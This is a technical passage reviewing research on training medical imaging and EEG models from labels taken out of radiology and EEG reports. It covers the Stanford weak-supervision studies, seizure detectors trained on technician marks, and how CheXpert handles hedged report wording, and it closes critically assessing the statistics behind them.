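### Chest, knee and head

For each task, the clinicians spent less than eight hours in total on the rules. A radiology fellow wrote the rules for each X-ray task, with several hours of programming help from a graduate student. Six rules served for both chest and knee. A radiology resident wrote the seven CT rules alone, mostly by listing the many ways to state that there is or isn't bleeding in the brain.

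| | Chest X-ray | Knee X-ray | Head CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Normal or abnormal | Normal or abnormal | Bleeding or none |
| Training data | 50,000 images | About 30,000 images from 3,008 exams | 4,000 scans |
| Rules | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| Source of the hand labels for training | One radiologist, during routine reading | One radiologist, during routine reading | One person reading each report |
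| Test set | 533 images | 356 exams | About 170 scans |
| Source of the test labels | Two radiologists | One radiologist | Two radiology fellows |
| Report labels compared with all hand labels | No significant difference | Several points better | No significant difference |

Each chest X-ray in this study is one image with its own report. The other two tasks are harder to supervise because one label covers many images. A knee exam contains about ten X-rays, and the label does not indicate which one shows the problem. The researchers gave every image the label of its exam. During testing, they averaged the model's scores across each exam's images.

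The head CT network took 32 slices of each scan and used an attention layer, a small component that learns how much weight to give each slice. Dunnmon and Ré describe a follow-up study in which the slices with high weights were the ones that contained the bleeding. The network had learned roughly where the bleeding was from labels that indicated only whether a scan contained any.

### How close the models came

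Across the four tasks, the models trained on report labels came within an average of 1.75 points of models trained on all the hand labels. They beat models trained on a tenth of the hand labels by an average of 10.25 points. Dunnmon and colleagues ran each model five times with different random seeds and compared the median runs.

The average of 1.75 seems to be a net figure, with the knee model's lead of several points offsetting some of the losses elsewhere. If so, the other three models were behind by a combined total of more than 7 points, and most of that was probably in the seizure task, the only one where the gap to the full set of hand labels was clearly significant in the preprint.

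In that preprint, written before the team added the LSTM, the models average 3.75 points below those trained on the full hand-labeled sets and 8.50 points above those trained on the smaller ones. In the ablation tests, the LSTM added about 4 points on chest X-rays and 4 on knee X-rays. That averages to 2 points over the four tasks, which accounts for the shortfall shrinking from 3.75 to 1.75. The knee model went from significantly worse than hand labels to significantly better. Because one extra modeling step can reverse the result, it is weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

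The comparison with a tenth of the hand labels is about cost, since it sets 50,000 report labels against 5,000 hand labels for chest X-rays. In an earlier study, *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs*, Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues (2018) measured how much the amount of training data matters there. They trained a model on the radiologists' routine labels and tested it on the same 533 images. Its AUROC was 0.84 with 2,000 training images, 0.95 with 20,000 and 0.96 with 200,000, and the last two did not differ significantly.

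The curve is therefore steep at 5,000 labels and flat at 50,000, where a model can tolerate a lot of random label noise. With the error rates of 30% and 10% from the earlier worked example, 50,000 labels carry about as much information as 18,000 clean ones, which would still be nearly enough. So the absence of a significant gap on chest X-rays does not mean that the report labels were as accurate as the radiologists' own.

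All four models improved as the researchers added report-labeled data without changing the rules. The chest X-ray model improved about as fast as it did with hand labels, which agrees with the theory. On head CT, report labels and hand labels gave nearly the same performance at every training set size. The knee model did very poorly with the least data, then improved faster than its hand-labeled counterpart. Dunnmon and colleagues suspect that averaging scores over an exam works badly when there is little training data.

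### The cost of hand labels

The study reports an average saving of 96% in labeling time. Dunnmon and Ré give 93% in their review. The baseline is hypothetical. The researchers multiplied the number of cases by published reading times, such as 6 minutes 38 seconds for a head CT, and did not time anyone labeling the images.

The paper describes the full hand-labeled sets as the product of "physician-years". At the reading times it reports, one radiologist would need about 1,360 hours, or two-thirds of a working year, to label 50,000 chest X-rays, and about 440 hours, or eleven weeks, to label 4,000 head CTs. These figures assume one reader per case, and medical studies often use several, so careful labeling could well take years of physician time. But the labels in this comparison did not take that long. The radiologists recorded the X-ray labels as part of their normal work, with almost no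 extra effort, and whoever labeled the CT training set read a report for each scan, which is presumably faster than examining 32 slices.

A hospital that already stores a normal-or-abnormal code with every X-ray doesn't need 20 rules to recover it from the text. The rules save more for a finding that nobody has coded, because the alternative is to pay radiologists to reread the images.

### What each step contributed

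Dunnmon and colleagues also trained end models on labels from partial versions of the pipeline. The simplest version took a majority vote of the rules, which resembles how most earlier studies extracted labels from reports. The full pipeline scored up to 6 points higher, but the source of the gain differed by task.

On chest X-rays, the LSTM accounted for nearly all the gain. It added about 4 points whether it was trained on the label model's output or on a majority vote, and those two versions were only 1 point apart. On knee X-rays, the LSTM did not help when trained on a majority vote. The label model alone scored 2 points higher than a majority vote, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.15), and training the LSTM on the label model's output added another 4. On head CT, the choice of version made little difference.

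The label model improved the text labels more than it improved the image models. On the two X-ray tasks, its labels for the development reports were on average 8.5 points better than those from a majority vote, but on its own it improved the knee image model by only 2 points and the chest model by little or nothing. One explanation is that many of the errors it corrected were unrelated to the images. The noise formula shows that such errors don't change how a model ranks patients, so removing them helps little when there is enough data.

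Dunnmon and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how radiologists write. Chest and knee X-rays can show many different problems, so each rule recognizes only a few of them and many reports match no rule. Bleeding in the brain is a single finding that radiologists describe in consistent terms, and seven rules covered every report. The researchers conclude that a majority vote may often be enough for such narrow tasks.

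Ratner and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the number of votes per case. Weighting the rules helps most when this number is moderate. With very few votes, the rules rarely conflict, so weighting can change little. With very many, the majority is almost always right, provided the rules beat chance on average. In the OpenI pilot, the 18 rules cast an average of only 2.3 votes per report, and the label model's accuracy was 7 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote.

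### Hand labels from the same reading

For head CT, one person read each report and decided whether it described bleeding, so the "hand-labeled" and rule-labeled models both learned from text. Comparing them tests whether seven rules can interpret a radiology report about as well as a person can, and it seems they can. If a radiologist missed a small bleed, both sets of labels would be wrong, and the gap between the models would not reveal the error. The labels' shared source also explains why the two scaling curves nearly coincide.

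The chest X-ray labels come more directly from the images, because the radiologist who examined each X-ray coded it as normal or abnormal at the time. But the same radiologist also wrote the report, as *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* notes in describing the 2018 study that supplied the 50,000 images. The code and the report record a single reading, made with the same knowledge of the patient, so a fracture the radiologist overlooked will be missing from both.

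People who know this work well have elsewhere treated these codes as weak labels. Dunnmon and Ré call them a "noisy supervision signal" and discuss the 2018 study as an example of weak supervision. The imaging researcher van Ginneken refers to "noisy labels derived from radiology reports" in an editorial on that study. In the 2020 comparison, however, the same kind of code is the hand-labeled standard. The knee labels came about the same way.

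The pilot may have had this problem too. The review *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* explains that OpenI's public annotations come from people who read the reports, first sorting them into normal and abnormal and then coding the abnormalities. If Ratner and colleagues used these annotations as their hand labels, the 4.2-point gap measures only how much worse the rules were than human readers of the same text.

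So none of the three imaging comparisons used training labels from someone who examined the images independently of the report. They measure the loss between a radiologist's reading and the label a program extracts from it. The loss between the image and the reading affects both sides of each comparison equally, so it cancels out. In Olatunji and colleagues' study of 1,000 chest X-rays, the loss between image and reading was the larger of the two when the label was whether an X-ray was normal.

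For chest X-rays at Stanford, however, the loss that cancels out was probably small. The 2018 model learned from the routine codes and reached an AUROC of 0.96 against labels from two radiologists, who examined the images without seeing the earlier label. Perfect training labels could have added at most 0.04. One reason is that the patients had not had previous imaging, as Van Ginneken notes, so the radiologist would seldom have had an earlier film for comparison. Reports like the one that mentions "decreased pulmonary edema" would therefore have been rare, whereas a hospital that trained on all its X-rays would have many more of them.

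In the 2018 study, Dunnmon and colleagues also averaged the model's score with the radiologist's original code, which raised the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.98. Averaging would have gained nothing if the model had made exactly the same mistakes as the people who labeled its training data. At least some of its errors were therefore its own, and it was right about some images that the radiologist had coded wrongly. According to van Ginneken, the model was still slightly less accurate overall than the radiologists' codes.

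### Twenty scans with bleeding

The claim that report labels did as well as hand labels rests on a DeLong test, which estimates how likely two equally good models are to differ this much by chance on the same patients. For chest X-rays and head CT, the p-values were above 0.38. Dunnmon and colleagues describe such results as "statistically equivalent", but a high p-value means only that the test did not find a difference. With few patients, the test would usually miss a real difference.

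Only 39 of the 340 scans in the head CT reference set showed bleeding, and the researchers used half of the set for tuning, which left about 20 positive scans for testing. If a model's true AUROC is 0.90, a standard approximation for 20 positives and 150 negatives gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way. A comparison between two models is more precise because both score the same scans. But if hand labels were 5 points better, the test would still more likely than not miss the difference, unless the two models ranked the scans almost identically.

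Dunnmon and colleagues were aware of the problem and repeated the split between tuning and testing five times. This protects against an unlucky split, but all five splits draw on the same 39 positives. To establish equivalence, they would have had to choose a tolerable gap in advance, say 3 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference fell within it. That would have required several times as many scans with bleeding.

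The knee result has a different weakness. One radiologist labeled all 356 test exams, so any habits of that reader are counted as correct. The report-labeled model's advantage over the model trained on the full set of hand labels was significant at the 5% level, but this was one of several comparisons in the study. Report labels could plausibly be better because an LSTM trained on thousands of reports averages out differences in which minor changes radiologists consider abnormal, whereas each routine code reflects one radiologist's threshold. The study did not test this explanation.

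### One hospital, one author per rule set

All the data came from Stanford, which the researchers list as their first limitation. Models of this kind can do worse at other sites. In *Development and multicenter validation of chest X-ray radiography interpretations*, a model trained on labels from reports had a mean AUROC over 25 signs of 0.87 for patients with symptoms at an academic hospital and 0.80 for those at eight community clinics. That drop is several times the average gap between report labels and hand labels in the Stanford study.

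It is also unclear how much the results depend on who writes the rules. One person wrote the rules for each imaging task, and in the preprint Dunnmon and colleagues acknowledge that rules by other radiologists would not give exactly the same model. Ratner and colleagues had earlier asked 14 researchers, most of them new to extracting information from text, to write rules that find married couples in news articles. After a day of instruction and practice, their average F1 score was 30.4, compared with 20.9 from spending the same seven hours labeling by hand. But individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7. Radiologists writing rules for their own reports should vary less, though nobody measured this for the imaging tasks.

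Van Ginneken raises the possibility that each hospital could train its own system on its own reports, so that no model would have to work everywhere. He expects that a generally applicable system would need data from many centers, and far more than 200,000 X-rays. Labeling from reports makes the local option more realistic, since a hospital could adapt the rules to its radiologists' phrasing in a day or so. The hospital would still need a few hundred images labeled by independent readers to measure how well its model works, and more for a rare finding such as bleeding in the brain.

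## Seizure detectors trained from reports and ward annotations

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use it to find seizures, including those with no outward sign, which can worsen brain injuries in intensive care patients. A reader examines 10 to 15 seconds of the recording at a time, looking for abnormal discharges. Seizure detection was the fourth task in the Stanford study by Dunnmon and colleagues, and the one where report labels performed worst relative to hand labels.

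### One report, hundreds of clips

The end model in that study received 12-second clips from 19 electrodes, each sampled 200 times a second, and predicted whether a seizure began in the clip. A report covers far more than one clip. The children's hospital had 36,644 recordings and 9,496 reports, or nearly four recordings per report, and some recordings appear in more than one report.

The total length of these EEG recordings is unclear. *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), which used the same recordings, gives an average length of 43.8 hours for children and 22.6 hours for adults. That would make nearly four million hours in total. But *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes* (Saab, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports only 68,920 hours for about the same number of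 patients at the same two hospitals. The totals roughly agree if the averages are actually in minutes. In that case, a typical report covers about three hours, or some 850 clips, and a seizure may begin in only one or two of them. The mismatch is much larger for patients who are monitored for days.

### Searching for the seizure

A neurologist and a computer scientist wrote 11 rules for the EEG reports, which can be several paragraphs long. As with head CT, the rules covered every report and their majority vote was already accurate, so interpreting the text was comparatively easy.

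Dunnmon and colleagues trained a small network, called a candidate extractor, to find the clips that a positive report refers to. It scores each clip using 551 features that earlier research had found useful for detecting seizures. They trained it on about 500 clips, including 100 in which a pediatric neurologist had identified a seizure onset. They then ran it on every recording with a positive report and kept the highest-scoring clips as positive examples. For negative examples, they took random clips from recordings without a positive report.

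They set the threshold so that the extractor had a precision of 100% and a recall of 15% on the same 500 clips. It picked out 15 of the 100 seizures and none of the other 400 clips. They had so many recordings that they could discard 85% of the seizures and still have enough to train on. The discarded seizures did not end up as negative examples, because those came from other recordings.

The perfect precision does not rule out an error rate high enough to matter. If the extractor wrongly accepted 1 in 200 seizure-free clips, it would still have a 13% chance of making no mistakes among 400. At that rate, ten reports with one seizure each, covering 8,500 clips, would yield about 42 false positives and one or two real onsets. The actual error rate may be far lower, but 400 clips cannot show that, especially since the extractor had already learned from them.

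The extractor finds seizures in the EEG rather than in the report, so the end model can learn the extractor's biases, as it can with any labeling rule applied to the model's own input. The extractor accepts the seizures that look most typical by standard measures, so the end model gets few examples of subtle ones. The report mainly helps by ruling out recordings in which no seizure occurred.

With 30,000 training examples, the report-labeled model did about as well as a model trained on 3,000 hand-labeled ones (the difference was not significant, with p = 0.27 in the 2019 preprint). A model trained on 30,000 hand-labeled examples was clearly better than the report-labeled model. Dunnmon and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of the task and the large differences between children's EEGs, but both affect the hand-labeled model too. The more likely cause is that only the report-labeled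 model was trained without the times of the seizures.

### Hand labels with a precision of 0.37

The hand labels in this comparison were marks that EEG technicians made at the times of possible seizures during routine care. Dunnmon and colleagues treated these as "full hand-labeled supervision". In a study published eight days earlier, Saab and colleagues, an overlapping team, called marks of this kind from the same 36,644 recordings "weak annotations".

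Technicians make most of the marks, and students, fellows and fully trained specialists make the rest. The marks are meant to help the doctor who later reads the recording. Technicians are told to mark anything suspicious, so they produce many false alarms. They don't have to mark every seizure, so when a patient has many, they usually mark only some.

To measure the quality of the marks, a board-certified epilepsy specialist annotated all 123 seizures in 112 recordings. Against these annotations, the marks had a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.45, which means that about 55 of roughly 150 marks were correct.

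The report labels thus did worse than the ward annotations, even though nearly two thirds of the annotations were wrong. The doctor starts from the annotations, reviews the recording and then writes the report, so the report should be more reliable about whether a seizure occurred. But the annotations show roughly when it occurred, which was apparently more useful for a model that reads 12-second clips.

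The comparison therefore does not measure how far report labels fall short of an expert's labels on EEG, and that gap could be larger. The test was sound because a pediatric neurologist had labeled its 250 seizure clips. Saab and colleagues suggest combining the two sources with Snorkel, which could also estimate how accurate each technician is. For example, a technician's mark in a recording whose report mentions no seizure is probably false.

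### Training on the marks

Saab and colleagues used the marked clips as positive examples and an equal number of random clips from unmarked recordings as negative examples. This gave them 25,386 training clips for children and 32,596 for adults.

Choosing the negatives this way makes the low recall almost harmless. A seizure the technicians skipped in a marked recording never enters the training set, and a random clip from an unmarked recording will rarely contain one. The low precision matters more. If 63% of the positive labels are false and nearly all the negative ones are right, $a$ in the earlier noise formula is close to 0 and $b$ is about 0.39. The children's clips would then be equivalent to about 9,500 clean ones, which is still plenty. But the formula assumes that nothing in the EEG predicts which marks are false, and people tend to mark things that look like seizures.

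The table compares the resulting network with three alternatives: the same network trained on about 240 expert-labeled clips, a random forest (an older machine-learning method) trained on the marks, and Persyst 13, a commercial seizure detector in clinical use.

| | Children, 12 s | Children, 60 s | Adults, 12 s | Adults, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, network trained on marks | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
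| F1, network trained on marks | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| F1, network trained on expert clips | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| F1, random forest trained on marks | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| F1, Persyst 13 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.65 |

On 60-second clips, the network beat Persyst by 0.16 for children and 0.11 for adults. The comparison on 12-second clips isn't very informative because Persyst detected almost nothing in them. All these figures come from small test sets of about 250 clips per age group, roughly a fifth of them with seizures. At that size, the margin of error for an AUROC of 0.91 is about 0.06 either way.

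The comparison with expert labels is about cost, as it was for chest X-rays. A network with 12.7 million parameters cannot learn much from 240 expert-labeled clips, and there were more than a hundred times as many marks. Saab and colleagues estimate that expert labels for the whole archive would take over 25,000 hours and cost $3 million, which few hospitals could afford. It remains unknown how well the network would do with expert labels compared with an equal number of marks.

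The figures also make the detector look more practical than it is. At one possible threshold for children, it catches 90% of the 12-second clips that contain seizures and has a false positive rate of 25%, meaning that it flags a quarter of the seizure-free clips. Saab and colleagues misread this rate as the share of flagged clips that are wrong. That share would be more than half even in their test set, where one clip in five contains a seizure. An hour of EEG has 300 clips, nearly all of them seizure-free, so the detector would raise about 75 false alarms. The researchers don't consider the detector good enough for final decisions, but they think it could help a doctor decide where to look first.

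### Other ages and other hospitals

A detector trained on one age group often did worse on the other. With 12-second clips, the model trained on children lost 26 points of AUROC on adults, and the model trained on adults lost 4 points on children. With 60-second clips, the losses were 7 and 14 points, respectively.

The researchers also exchanged models with Temple University Hospital. Trained students had labeled the seizure times in Temple's public collection by hand. On Stanford's test set, the Temple model scored 24 points below the Stanford model. On Temple's test set, the Stanford model scored only 4 points below the Temple model. Retraining just the last two layers of the Stanford model on Temple's data gave a score 10 points higher than training a model on that data from scratch. The network had learned something about seizures from the rough marks that was useful elsewhere. However,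 the Stanford training set was also far larger, so these results do not show that rough marks are better than careful labels.

Saab and colleagues conclude that each hospital could train or adapt a detector using the marks its staff already make. The hospital would need people who can train models, or an outside company to do it.

### Evidence outside the clip

An EEG specialist examined some of the mistakes the children's model made on 12-second clips. In one false alarm, the model gave a stretch of rhythmic activity a seizure probability of 0.7 to 0.9. The specialist had ruled out a seizure because the patient's behavior did not change, and because the rhythm did not evolve over a longer period and resembled the patient's activity between seizures. A 12-second clip contains none of that information. In a different context, a specialist could have interpreted the same 12 seconds as a seizure.

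One of the missed seizures began with slow waves over the front of the brain, a pattern that also occurs without a seizure. About 25 seconds later, it had become an unmistakable sharp rhythm, which the model recognized. A person who has seen the later part can go back and mark the beginning, but a model that reads one clip at a time can at best average over all the patients whose EEG looks like this at first.

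Giving the model a longer clip recovers some of this evidence. Going from 12 to 60 seconds raised the AUROC by 12 points for adults and 2 for children. Saab and colleagues think this may be because adults have more seizures that start in one place and evolve slowly. The extra signal may not explain the whole gain, though. Technicians usually place their marks near the start of a seizure, but not always, and a mark 20 seconds late is more likely to fall within a 60-second clip than a 12-second one.

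A longer clip does not help when the evidence for a seizure was on video. The people who made the marks could sometimes watch the patient, so they may have marked a seizure even when the EEG showed nothing. In that case, the model receives ordinary EEG labeled "seizure". Saab and colleagues do not measure how common these clips are, so it is unclear how many of the 63% of marks that the expert rejected came from video and how many from misjudgment.

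### Copied mistakes

The 2024 study used the short notes that technicians type with each mark, such as "sz", "spasm" or "absence", and sometimes "x" for an abnormality they cannot identify. Two specialists went through the 1,000 most common notes and wrote text-matching rules for 26 kinds of event, including seizures, spikes, slow waves and movement. According to the notes, about 25,000 of the 4.1 million one-minute clips in the training set contained a seizure onset.

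A model trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.733 for one trained on 16,058 expert-labeled clips, 408 of which contained a seizure onset. Both figures are lower than the 2020 figures, probably because the specialists now labeled entire recordings, so the test included everything that occurs between seizures.

Saab and colleagues found a false positive rate of 0.08 overall but 0.27 on clips that technicians had wrongly marked as seizures, the highest for any kind of event. They attribute this to the model learning the technicians' mistakes from its training labels. Theory predicts this when label errors depend on features visible in the input. But clips that confuse technicians are also hard to classify, so a model trained on perfect labels might have got them wrong too. Testing the expert-trained model on the same clips would have helped to separate the two explanations.

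The notes also contained a partial remedy, because they recorded other events besides seizures. A model that learns only "seizure" or "no seizure" has to treat quiet sleep and seizure-like slow waves as the same class. When the researchers trained it to recognize all 26 kinds of event, its AUROC for seizures rose from 0.856 to 0.915 with no additional labeling. Saab, Tang and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the same title, give the figures by age: from 0.829 to 0.912 for children and from 0.894 to 0.927 for adults. False alarms per day fell by about half. Most of the benefit came from the labels for abnormal events, since leaving out labels such as sleep or eye opening made little difference.

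### Matching sentences to moments

In *EEG-Language Pretraining for Highly Label-Efficient Clinical Phenotyping*, Gijsen and Ritter (2024) returned to the reports and tried to do without a separate search for the seizure. They trained a network on 15,144 Temple recordings and 11,785 reports that give no times for events. They cut the recordings into short crops and the reports into sentences or paragraphs. The EEG network turns each crop into a vector, and a language model does the same for each piece of text. Training makes vectors from the same patient more similar than those from different patients.

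Most sentences describe only part of a recording, so it would be wrong to match each sentence to every crop. Let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between crop $j$ and sentence $k$, and let $P_k$ be the set of crops from that sentence's own recording. The penalty for the sentence is

$$-\log \frac{\frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{j \in P_k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}},$$

where the lower sum covers crops from all the patients in the batch. The constant $\tau$, which they set to 0.3, controls how strongly the best matches dominate. A crop with a similarity of 0.8 counts $e^{(0.8-0.2)/0.3}$, or 7.4, times as much as one with 0.2. The network can therefore attach a sentence about a seizure to the crops that seem to fit it and largely ignore the rest.

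In one recording outside the training set, the phrase "seizures arising from the right hemisphere" matched best at moments of clear right-sided seizure activity. Gijsen and Ritter show several such examples and some failures, but do not measure how often the network finds the right moment.

Their other results suggest that reports can replace labels for classifying whole recordings, which is what reports describe, but not for classifying five-second crops. The network judged whether a whole recording was abnormal by comparing the EEG with phrases such as "the EEG is abnormal". With no labels beyond the reports, it reached an AUROC of 0.916, against 0.918 for a network trained on 2,712 labeled recordings. To detect seizures in five-second crops, it also needed labeled crops. With all the labels, it scored 0.915, slightly above the 0.904 of a network trained on labels alone. With 1% of them,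 it scored 0.790, below the other network's 0.840.

Part of the benefit may come from the network learning that crops from one recording belong together, which it can do even with the wrong report, rather than from the neurologists' words. When Gijsen and Ritter shuffled the reports among patients, one version of their method still nearly matched the best EEG-only method at detecting abnormal recordings. The correct reports did help, since the full method was about 9 points better than the best EEG-only method when only 1% of the labels were available.

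### Reading the whole recording

The mismatch disappears if the model receives as much EEG as the report describes. Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun (2026) do this in *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*. Their system, CELM, compresses every ten seconds of EEG into one vector and passes the vectors for up to about three hours of EEG to a language model, which writes the report. They trained and tested it on 9,922 reports from two Boston hospitals.

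The program that prepares CELM's training data sorts each report into EEG findings and clinical context, such as the patient's history, which the EEG cannot show. CELM learns to write only the findings, and it can receive the history as an input. This removes a source of labels that the model could never predict from the EEG, although a neurologist's interpretation of the findings may still depend on the history.

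CELM uses the order of events. When the researchers shuffled the ten-second pieces, the word overlap between its reports and the real ones fell by 38.5%, about as much as when they replaced the EEG with noise. On a sample of 30 reports, CELM distinguished normal recordings from abnormal ones better than the alternatives did, but it often called mildly abnormal recordings normal, even after describing the abnormal pattern correctly.

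Pradeepkumar and colleagues left about a fifth of the available reports out of their evaluation, including all those that refer to more than one recording session. At one hospital, they also excluded recordings longer than 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours). The test therefore includes few patients who need monitoring for days, whose reports are the hardest to match to a moment in the EEG.

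## Turning hedged report wording into training targets

Radiologists often write that a finding is "possible" or "cannot be excluded", and anyone who trains a model on their reports has to turn this wording into numbers. CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, is useful for comparing ways to do this because its labeler gives hedged mentions their own label, "uncertain". The training set has about as many uncertain labels as positive ones for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung (29,377 and 29,333), and more than three times as many for pneumonia.

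### How the labeler recognizes a hedge

The labeler first searches the impression section of a report for mentions of the 14 findings, using a long list of phrases compiled by radiologists. It then applies rules that match grammatical patterns in the sentence to classify each mention as negative, uncertain or positive.

It runs these rules in three passes. The first looks for hedges that contain negative wording, the second for plain negations, and the third for the remaining hedges, such as "may represent". A mention that matches no rule counts as positive, which presumably explains the Boston patient's pneumonia label. The order matters for a sentence like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". One negation rule matches "exclude" followed by a finding, so a labeler that started with negations would mark the pneumothorax as absent. Irvin and colleagues therefore put "cannot exclude" in the first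 pass, which classifies the mention as uncertain.

Finally, the labeler combines the mentions of each finding into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. A finding with no mentions stays blank. The table shows the output for an example report from Irvin and colleagues.

| Wording in the report | Label |
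|---|---|
| "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" | Enlarged heart-and-vessel outline: negative |
| "diffuse reticular pattern" | Lung opacity: positive |
| "can be seen with an atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change" | Pneumonia: uncertain |
| "no focal consolidation" | Consolidation: negative |
| "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" | Pleural effusion and pneumothorax: negative |
| "old right rib fractures" | Fracture: positive |

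The other seven labels, including atelectasis and edema, are blank.

Hedges are harder to recognize than negations. On 1,000 reports annotated by two radiologists, CheXpert's labeler had an average F1 score of 0.770 for uncertain labels, compared with 0.899 for negative ones. Its scores for uncertain labels ranged from 0.286 for lung opacity to 0.936 for atelectasis. The older labeler behind ChestX-ray14 did much worse, scoring 0.167 for uncertain pneumothorax, compared with 0.762 for CheXpert's.

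### Five treatments

Let $p$ be the probability the model assigns to a finding. The training penalty is $-\ln p$ if the label is positive and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is negative. Irvin and colleagues compared five ways to handle the uncertain labels.

| Treatment | Penalty for an uncertain label |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | $0$ |
| Count it as negative | $-\ln(1-p)$ |
| Count it as positive | $-\ln p$ |
| Self-training | $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$ |
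| Third class | $-\ln p_u$ |

Ignoring a label removes only that finding from the penalty, so the X-ray still trains the model on its other findings. With $y_o$ as the label for finding $o$, and the square bracket as in the label model's formula, the full penalty for one X-ray is

$$L = -\sum_o [y_o \neq u]\,\big(y_o \ln p_o + (1-y_o)\ln(1-p_o)\big).$$

Self-training starts by training a model without the uncertain labels. That model's prediction $q$ for each uncertain case then becomes the target in a second round of training, while the definite labels stay the same. The third-class model has three outputs per finding, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_u$, which add up to 1. At test time it drops the uncertain output and reports $p_1/(p_0+p_1)$.

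Suppose that among X-rays that look alike, 30% have a positive label, 20% a negative one and 50% an uncertain one. Given enough data, a model that counts uncertain labels as negative will score all of these X-rays at 0.30, and one that counts them as positive will score them at 0.80. Ignoring the uncertain labels leaves three positives for every two negatives, which gives 0.60. In self-training, the first model labels the uncertain cases 0.60, so a second model trained on all the cases also scores them at $0.30 + 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.60$. A model that treats uncertain as a third class learns all three shares, and leaving out the uncertain share gives $0.30/(0.20+0.30) = 0.60$. With unlimited data, three of the five treatments would produce the same scores, so any difference between them must come from limited data or chance.

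Every treatment assumes a value for $r$, the share of hedged cases that have the finding. If the definite labels are right, the correct score in this example is $0.30 + 0.50r$. Counting hedged cases as negative assumes $r = 0$, and counting them as positive assumes $r = 1$. The other three treatments assume that hedged cases have the finding as often as definite cases with similar images do.

### Results on 200 X-ray studies

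Irvin and colleagues tested the treatments on 200 studies that three radiologists had labeled from the images. For each treatment, they trained the network three times and averaged the predictions of 30 saved versions. The table gives the AUROC for the five findings they compared.

| | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
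| Negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

They tested the best treatment against the worst for each finding, and only two differences were significant. For atelectasis, counting hedges as positive beat counting them as negative (p = 0.03). For an enlarged heart, treating hedges as a third class beat ignoring them (p < 0.01). The 4-point gap for consolidation was not significant.

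These p-values are probably somewhat too low. Five treatments form ten pairs, and choosing to compare the highest and lowest scorers after seeing the results makes the gap look more certain than it is. The researchers also used the same 200 studies to choose which saved versions of each network to average. The atelectasis result has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the ranking of the middle treatments is unreliable.

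### Why the findings differ

Irvin and colleagues suspect that radiologists usually write "possible atelectasis" when they think atelectasis is the most likely finding, which would make $r$ high and explain why counting the phrase as positive works. The scoring also helps, because the radiologists who labeled the test images could mark a finding as "uncertain likely", and those cases counted as positive.

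Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, often appears in the same sentence, as in the very common phrase "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation". The labeler marks both as uncertain. In such cases, the radiologists who labeled the images often settled on atelectasis and ruled out consolidation. When they did, any rule that treats the two hedges alike gets one of them wrong. Counting both as positive is particularly bad for consolidation, because it teaches the model to mistake atelectasis for consolidation. This fits the low score of 0.899. Irvin and colleagues write that counting hedges as negative works best for consolidation, but in their results three other treatments score slightly higher.

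Some uncertain labels for an enlarged heart come from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", where the doubt corresponds to something visible. Others come from phrases such as "stable cardiac contours", which compare the heart with an earlier film. A stable heart can be normal or twice the normal size, so the phrase gives no information about $r$, and no fixed target is right for it. Irvin and colleagues think the third class helps because it makes the network learn what a borderline heart looks like. With unlimited data, using the third class and ignoring the uncertain labels would converge, so the benefit would have to come from learning useful features sooner.

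For their final model, they counted hedged mentions as positive for atelectasis and edema, treated them as a third class for an enlarged heart and pleural effusion, and used self-training for consolidation.

### Counting blanks as negative

All five treatments also label a finding negative when the report doesn't mention it, a choice that gets less attention. For every finding, CheXpert's published counts of positive, uncertain and negative labels add up to all 187,641 training studies, so the negatives must include the unmentioned findings. In the example report, atelectasis and edema become negative because the radiologist did not mention them.

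Leaving the blanks out would be worse for findings that radiologists seldom report as absent. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, analyzed 1,473 reports from MIMIC-CXR, another public collection of chest X-rays. Among the definite mentions of atelectasis, 408 were positive and only 11 negative, so a model trained without blanks would have almost no examples of lungs without it. Pneumothorax had 43 positive mentions and 854 negative ones, since radiologists routinely rule it out. Dropping the blanks for that finding would still leave plenty of negatives.

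Some findings left blank are present in the image. A radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not add that the heart is enlarged, because the reader will assume it. Rabaey and colleagues try to fill in such omissions. With radiologists and an oncologist, they listed the signs that accompany each of 14 diagnoses more than 80% of the time, and a program adds those signs whenever a report mentions the diagnosis. It added 4,761 findings to the 14,049 already extracted. The program does not mark signs as absent when a report rules out a diagnosis, since "no pneumonia" does not imply a clear lung. Nobody has compared the added findings with the images, and a patient with heart failure and a normal-sized heart would get a wrong label.

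### Targets between 0 and 1

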